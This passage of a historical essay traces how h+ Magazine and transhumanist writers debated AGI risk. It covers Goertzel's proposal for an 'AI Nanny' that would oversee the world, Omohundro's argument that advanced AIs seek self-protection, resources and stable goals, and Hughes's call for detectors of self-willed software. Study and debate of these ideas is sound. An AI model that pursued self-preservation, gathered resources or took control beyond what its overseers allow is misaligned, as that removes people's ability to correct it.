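The argument depends mostly on the fourth, because without it people might as well build a Friendly AI directly. Goertzel supported it by arguing that a Friendly AI has to keep its goals while it rewrites itself into something vastly more intelligent, and nobody knows how to make it do that. The Nanny would stay roughly as it is, which he thought reduced the task to a very large science and engineering project.

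Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute disagreed. According to an entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, they argued that a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. The disagreement depends on which part of Friendly AI is hard, because Goertzel avoided the problem of keeping goals stable but not that of giving a powerful machine the right goals to begin with. To follow the rule about what most humans would oppose, for example, the Nanny must predict how billions of people would react to a plan they have never heard of, and the answer may depend on how the plan is described to them. Goertzel conceded that specifying the goals was "a tough problem, without a perfect solution", and that the Nanny might also misinterpret the instruction to listen to corrections. A Nanny is probably somewhat easier than a Friendly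 AI, but Goertzel's argument depends on its being much easier, which he didn't show.

His premise also depended on the AGI's design. He expected advanced AGI to have explicit, written goals, like his own OpenCog system, and he admitted that turning an AGI into a Nanny might be harder if its designers had a weak understanding of its inner workings. He was thinking of brain emulations, but the description also fits today's large language models, whose developers train them without writing down the goals the models end up with.

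Goertzel's answer to Omohundro is the weakest part of the article. Omohundro argued that almost any advanced AI will try to protect itself, gather resources and preserve its goals, because these help it achieve nearly any other goal. Goertzel replied that the argument was mainly about AIs competing with rivals of similar strength, and that the Nanny would have none. But an AI with no rivals can still benefit from more resources. Goertzel also relied on one of these tendencies when he said that the Nanny would have no reason to change its goals.

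He asked what would happen if someone found a fatal flaw shortly after the Nanny was switched on, and answered only "Oops." He said he found the idea of the Nanny odious and compared it to government, which he also disliked but thought necessary. Readers of the IEET's copy were divided. One objected that somebody else might build a warlike AGI first, and two were reminded of *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, a film in which a defence computer takes over the world.

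### Hughes and the politics of machine minds

James Hughes had used the same film as a warning four years earlier. In *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?*, a talk at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, Hughes (2007) said that AGI was likely and "probably very dangerous". He warned that people might use it for malicious or stupid ends, or that it might develop aims of its own. He thought the Friendly AI project was worthwhile but doubted that it would be enough, partly because a machine could edit its own moral intuitions. He also expected machine minds to be very alien, and said that his family had kept a gecko for ten years without his ever feeling that he was communicating with it.

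He made five proposals. Designers should try to give machines the ability to recognise human sentience and perhaps feel empathy for it. Governments and security firms should build systems to detect and counter self-willed software. People should enhance their own intelligence to compete. Industrialised countries should pay everyone a social wage out of what robots produce. Finally, societies should decide which minds have which rights and duties. A machine that could understand and meet the obligations of a democracy should be able to vote and own property. It would need a licence for abilities as dangerous as a car, and democratic governments would control any comparable to a bomb.

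The proposal for detectors came from that week's news about the Storm Worm, malicious software that had taken over as many as two million computers and was attacking researchers who tried to study it. Hughes thought software could cause trouble without being as intelligent as a person, just as cockroaches do. He wanted AI researchers to talk to the people who already negotiated international controls on dangerous software. He also recognized that the police would need powerful AI of their own, and might control it about as well as a soldier controls an elephant in battle. The AI Nanny has the same problem on a much larger scale, and no person would be controlling it.

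Goertzel and Pitt argued in the IEET's own journal that government controls of this kind were unlikely to work. They divided the future into the periods before and after an "AGI Sputnik" moment, when some achievement would convince the public and politicians that human-level AI was close. Before it, a ban would have to separate AGI from ordinary AI, and a workshop of a dozen specialists had failed to agree on a test for doing so. Afterwards, they argued, the benefits would be so obvious that not every country would give them up, and a secret AGI project would be much harder to detect than a nuclear test. A ban that failed might leave the work to countries that cared less about ethics. These objections are strong against a ban but much weaker against licensing, which doesn't require anyone to stop their research.

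They instead offered nine ways to improve the odds. Three concern the machine, which should be able to learn ethics in all the ways people do, from reasoning to habit and empathy, have teachers who act on the ethics they teach, and have a stable hierarchy of goals. A fourth is to keep the early stages of self-improvement slow, with people closely involved. Three social proposals are to link AGI to the "global brain" of people and computers online, build consensus between people who disagree, and create a community of AGIs that support one another. The last two are to develop the ethical theory alongside the software, and to build advanced AGI "sooner not later".

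The ninth proposal sounds reckless beside the fourth, but Goertzel and Pitt argued that as computers improve, people who care little about ethics could reach AGI by brute force, so careful researchers should get there while it still takes insight. That was a reasonable bet in 2012, but they lost it. OpenCog is not among the systems that now lead the field, which depend on enormous amounts of computing power.

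### Editorial lines and shared authors

An editorial line on AI risk is hard to find in either outlet. h+ gave space to Yudkowsky and Anissimov as well as to Goertzel, and its standards for what to print were loose. In late 2010 it carried Goertzel's article about "exciting" experimental results on precognition, as he mentioned on his blog. The IEET had a political position, technoprogressivism, and Hughes's proposals follow from it. But its journal also printed a case against government controls, and its website hosted a plan for an AI that would run the world.

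The magazine and the IEET also shared material, and in 2011 many of the same arguments appeared on both sites, often by the same writer. The IEET's copy of the AI Nanny article, dated 5 September 2011, is labelled "H+ Magazine", and its author's note lists Goertzel as an IEET fellow. The Institute had posted the intelligence explosion essay on 22 March, under Loosemore's name alone and without crediting the magazine.

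## Did h+ Magazine change how transhumanists discuss AGI?

If h+ Magazine had much influence, later writers should have cited its articles, reused them, argued about them elsewhere or credited the magazine with an idea. Some did cite, reuse or argue about its articles, but most of the examples are small. Writers have generally credited ideas about AGI to the author rather than the magazine. Its main AI authors also published in journals, on blogs and on mailing lists, so an article could have spread just as well without h+.

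### The download figure

In a March 2009 press release on Nanowerk, the magazine's publisher, Better Humans LLC, reported "400,000+ downloads" of the first issue, a PDF, and took them as a sign of how fast interest in the subject was growing. The company was about to offer print subscriptions, so it had a reason to choose a flattering figure. The download count may also overstate readership, since people can download a file twice or never open it.

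The issue had very little on AGI, and even if 400,000 people did read it, that figure does not show how many read the main AGI articles of 2010 and 2011.

### Three articles after publication

h+ published the AGI-09 survey eleven months before the academic version appeared. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, reported the full results in the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*. Baum's website lists the h+ article under the paper as its "non-technical summary", with links to two blog discussions of it, one in Italian.

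Within a month, another blogger attacked the article in *when will the computers get radically brilliant?* (2010). The blogger objected that people who attend an AGI conference are the most likely to believe in AGI, and that even there 9 of the 21 thought superhuman machines would never come. In an earlier survey quoted in the article, 41% of respondents put human-level AI more than 50 years away and another 41% said never. The blogger therefore called the article's mid-century conclusion "simply without merit". That was a fair criticism of the evidence, but the post's other argument has held up poorly. It quoted a roboticist who thought it silly to expect human-level AI within twenty years when nobody understood the 214 neurons of a lobster. A commenter asked whether anyone needed to understand the brain first, and developers have since made most of their progress without doing so.

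Researchers cite the journal paper rather than the magazine article, which is unsurprising because only the paper had the numbers. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, an entry in a research group's collection of AI forecasts, summarises the paper and repeats the point about who attends such conferences. It also notes that, because of a typing error, some respondents were asked to imagine $1 billion in funding instead of $100 billion. It reproduces a chart of every participant's estimate of the chance of a bad outcome, which the magazine had left out.

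The magazine probably did more for the essay on the intelligence explosion. It published the essay on 7 March 2011, less than seven weeks after Sandberg posted his list of bottlenecks. A reader then linked to the h+ version on Less Wrong. The resulting thread, *[link] Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, is the clearest case of the magazine starting an argument about AGI elsewhere.

The reader who posted the link thought the essay dismissed software complexity too quickly. Designing a circuit involves problems like the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through many cities. Every known method of solving such problems exactly becomes impractically slow as they grow. If no quicker method exists, each generation of faster chips may help less in designing the next. This is a gap in the essay, though perhaps not a fatal one, since engineers already make do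 with approximate answers.

Another commenter argued that many discoveries depend on luck, and that a perfectly rational machine would miss the ones people make by accident. Someone replied that a rational machine would also explore at random if that worked, but conceded that useful improvements might be so rare that no search method finds them reliably. This concession is close to Hanson's 1998 objection.

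In 2012 Loosemore and Goertzel turned the essay into a chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*, an academic collection. The chapter's references include Sandberg's post to the Extropians' list but nothing from h+. The editors printed it with a reply by Peter Bishop, a professional futurist, who questioned the assumption that an AGI would understand its own design. He argued that people might build one without understanding it themselves, especially if it were a neural network. His objection is stronger now than it was in 2012, because today's leading systems are neural networks that their developers can't fully explain. But an AGI could still improve such systems by trial and error, as people have.

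Goertzel rewrote the AI Nanny article for philosophers. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers had analysed the idea of an intelligence explosion and suggested that if no Singularity comes in the next few centuries, the most likely reason is that people or machines will have given up trying. In *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, published in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, Goertzel (2012) offered the Nanny as one way this could happen. He even considered a Nanny that would prevent the Singularity for ever, although his earlier article had treated permanent restrictions as undesirable. The same volume included papers by the philosopher Daniel Dennett and by Hanson, so the idea now had readers who may never have read h+.

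Less Wrong's wiki also has an entry on the proposal. In *Nanny AI*, TerminalAwareness and Dixon-Luinenburg list the Nanny's features and report Muehlhauser and Salamon's objection to it. They name Goertzel throughout but don't mention the magazine in the text. Goertzel was already discussing the idea elsewhere, so he would very likely have written the paper anyway.

### Citations in a survey of AGI risk

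The best single test of the magazine's standing among researchers is *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey that tried to map every response to AGI risk proposed by then. The table counts how many of the survey's 314 references are from h+ and from some of its rivals.

| Where the work appeared | References |
| --- | --- |
| h+ Magazine | 1 |
| Extropy | 1 |
| *Journal of Evolution and Technology* | 5 |
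| Less Wrong | 5 |
| The Singularity Institute's website | 6 |
| *Singularity Hypotheses* | 7 |
| *Journal of Consciousness Studies* | 9 |

The h+ article is "Problem solved", M. Anderson's December 2010 piece on unfriendly AI. The reference from Extropy is Hanson's 1994 essay on uploads. Of the five articles in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, the two by Moravec and Bostrom predate the IEET. The other three, one by Goertzel and Pitt and two about uploading, were published after it was founded.

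Sotala and Yampolskiy cited the academic versions of all three articles traced above. They also cited eleven works that Goertzel wrote alone or as lead author. These came from journals, conference proceedings, his blog and his websites, and none from h+.

A count like this understates how many people read the magazine, because academics prefer to cite journals. Sotala also worked for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as the Singularity Institute had been renamed, and would have known its publications well. But the magazine's informality alone can't explain the result, since he and Yampolskiy cited five posts from Less Wrong.

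They thought the Nanny had promise but weren't sure anyone could make it work. They doubted that specifying its goals would be much easier than specifying those of a freer AGI, and they left it out of their list of the most promising proposals.

### The mailing list, Less Wrong and *Superintelligence*

Transhumanists had better places than h+ Magazine to argue about AGI. The main arguments had appeared on the Extropians' list ten years before h+ existed, and Sandberg's post added new ones there in 2011. Less Wrong had regular commenters and long threads, and its members included people from the Singularity Institute.

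In January 2012, Goertzel began a long written exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, as part of a series of interviews about AGI. They agreed on more than the quarrel over the "Scary Idea" suggests. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) starts with a list of points on which they seemed to agree: AGI was likely this century, it might be an existential risk, and it would take careful effort to make it turn out well.

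Muehlhauser and Goertzel disagreed about how to reason. Muehlhauser trusted probability theory and decision theory as ideals that people and machines should approximate. Goertzel replied that the proofs behind those ideals assume more computing power than any real mind has. He also suspected that precognition was real and that science as it stood might be unable to explain it fully.

Part of the exchange bears directly on AI risk. Goertzel defined intelligence as achieving complex goals in complex environments, whatever the goals are. Yet he felt that reshaping every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse was a "STUPID goal", somehow out of harmony with the cosmos. Muehlhauser answered that it was stupid only by Goertzel's own goals. Muehlhauser had the stronger argument, because an AI that didn't share Goertzel's feeling would have no reason to act on it. h+ had published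 a similar argument between Goertzel and Anissimov nine months earlier, but this time the Institute's own director ran the discussion, on a site the Institute's people already used.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, too late for Sotala and Yampolskiy to consider it properly in their survey. They apologised for this in a footnote and called the book an important work in the field. Later writers treat it as a standard source. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a critical study of how people talk about AGI, cites the book as an example of warnings about human extinction.

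Histories of the subject also tend to start well before h+. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) attributes the early transhumanist predictions about AI to Moravec, Minsky, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, citing work from 1988 to 1999. It gives some credit to the World Transhumanist Association, which later launched h+. The association's 1998 declaration supported the well-being of all sentient beings, including artificial ones, and Hughes reported in 2005 that 70% of members favoured human rights for harmless robots that think and feel as people do.

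### Transhumanists on AI since 2023

In his online newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, More published "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" in June 2025 and "The Non-Singular Singularity" that August. Both titles fit the "Surge" he predicted in 1998, so rapid progress in AI doesn't seem to have changed his mind.

David Wood, who runs events for the group London Futurists, worries more about disaster. Wood (2023) adopted the slogan "harness acceleration" in *Cutting back, in order to move forward better*. He wants people to speed up vital technology and work towards a good AI Singularity, but not to let progress "run amok" and end in an AI-induced catastrophe. This position is close to the IEET's technoprogressivism, a term Wood also uses.

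The same post shows how fragile transhumanist media can be. Wood was closing the political party he had helped to start in 2015 and looking for someone to take over H+Pedia, an online encyclopedia of transhumanism with 4,915 pages. Hosting cost only about £400 a year, but he thought about half the pages should be removed and had no time to do it. He planned to shut the site down if nobody took it over by June 2024.

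It is harder to say where Humanity+ now stands as an organisation, and the evidence on Goertzel is second-hand. In October 2023, Sirius interviewed the philosopher Émile Torres for Mindplex, an online magazine that Goertzel runs. In the interview, Torres and Sirius (2023), *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, Sirius described Goertzel as a humanist who was still trying to build AGI and wanted to "lift everybody". Sirius is a friend of Goertzel and was writing for Goertzel's own magazine, and his description doesn't establish what Goertzel now thinks about the risks.

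### The TESCREAL argument

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL in 2023 for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Rationalism here means the movement around Less Wrong. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and longtermists give great moral weight to people who may live in the far future.

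Their main paper was published in *First Monday* in 2024. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, summarises the argument that the ideals behind the race to AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics tradition, and that the old prejudices about race, class and disability remain widespread among the people pursuing it. According to this argument, they therefore build systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" helps them avoid accountability. *Whose Safety?* (2026) goes further, arguing that the humanity AI safety promises to save leaves out Black people.

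In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, written for Truthdig, Torres (2023) argued that people who fear AGI and people who want it quickly share one worldview. Torres noted that the investor Marc Andreessen, an AI enthusiast, had called himself a "TESCREAList" on Twitter. Torres accepted that Microsoft and Google also want profits, but thought money explained only part of the race to build AGI.

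In the interview with Sirius, Torres cited DeepMind as evidence of the link to today's companies. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis went to transhumanist conferences. Another co-founder, Shane Legg, spoke at the Singularity Summit and received $100,000 from the Singularity Institute's Canadian branch. This is good evidence that the founders knew these ideas, but weaker evidence that the ideas are why companies are racing now.

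Several writers have objected to the label "TESCREAL". Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asked whether anyone can learn anything about Silicon Valley from it. Hughes and the researcher Eli Sennesh linked the attack on TESCREAL to conspiracy theories in an article, and they were still disputing the acronym in 2025 on the Bungacast podcast episode *Are we living in fast times*. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applied the critics' own method to them, tracing their language to twentieth-century arguments about Christian prophecy.

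The overlap is real, since Bostrom and Yudkowsky fit most of the seven labels. But where an idea came from doesn't show whether it is true, and that applies to the Forum post as much as to Gebru and Torres. The label also explains little about behaviour if it covers both people who want to stop AGI and people who want to speed it up. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* has a similar problem. It counts Yudkowsky and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as cyberlibertarians in a debate that it says encourages "unregulated progress", although both men have asked governments to restrain AI.

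Torres conceded to Sirius that many people in Silicon Valley wouldn't call themselves transhumanists, that the movement included democratic socialists such as Hughes, and that the acronym was meant to "gesture at the worst aspects" of the movement. Torres defended this focus by arguing that the worst aspects had become the most influential, and that Hughes had mattered far less than Bostrom. That may be right, but a label designed to pick out a movement's worst aspects can't fairly describe the whole movement.

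Neither side seems to have used h+ Magazine as evidence. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a website based on the 2024 paper, places More, the Extropy Institute and Goertzel in the bundle. *Deep Hype* cites Goertzel's 2010 book *A Cosmist Manifesto* for his views. The magazine comes up in the Mindplex interview because Sirius used to edit it. He recalled that between 2007 and 2010 he mostly heard about life extension and other enhancements, and very little about sacrificing living people for trillions of future ones. Torres replied, "That sounds right to me."
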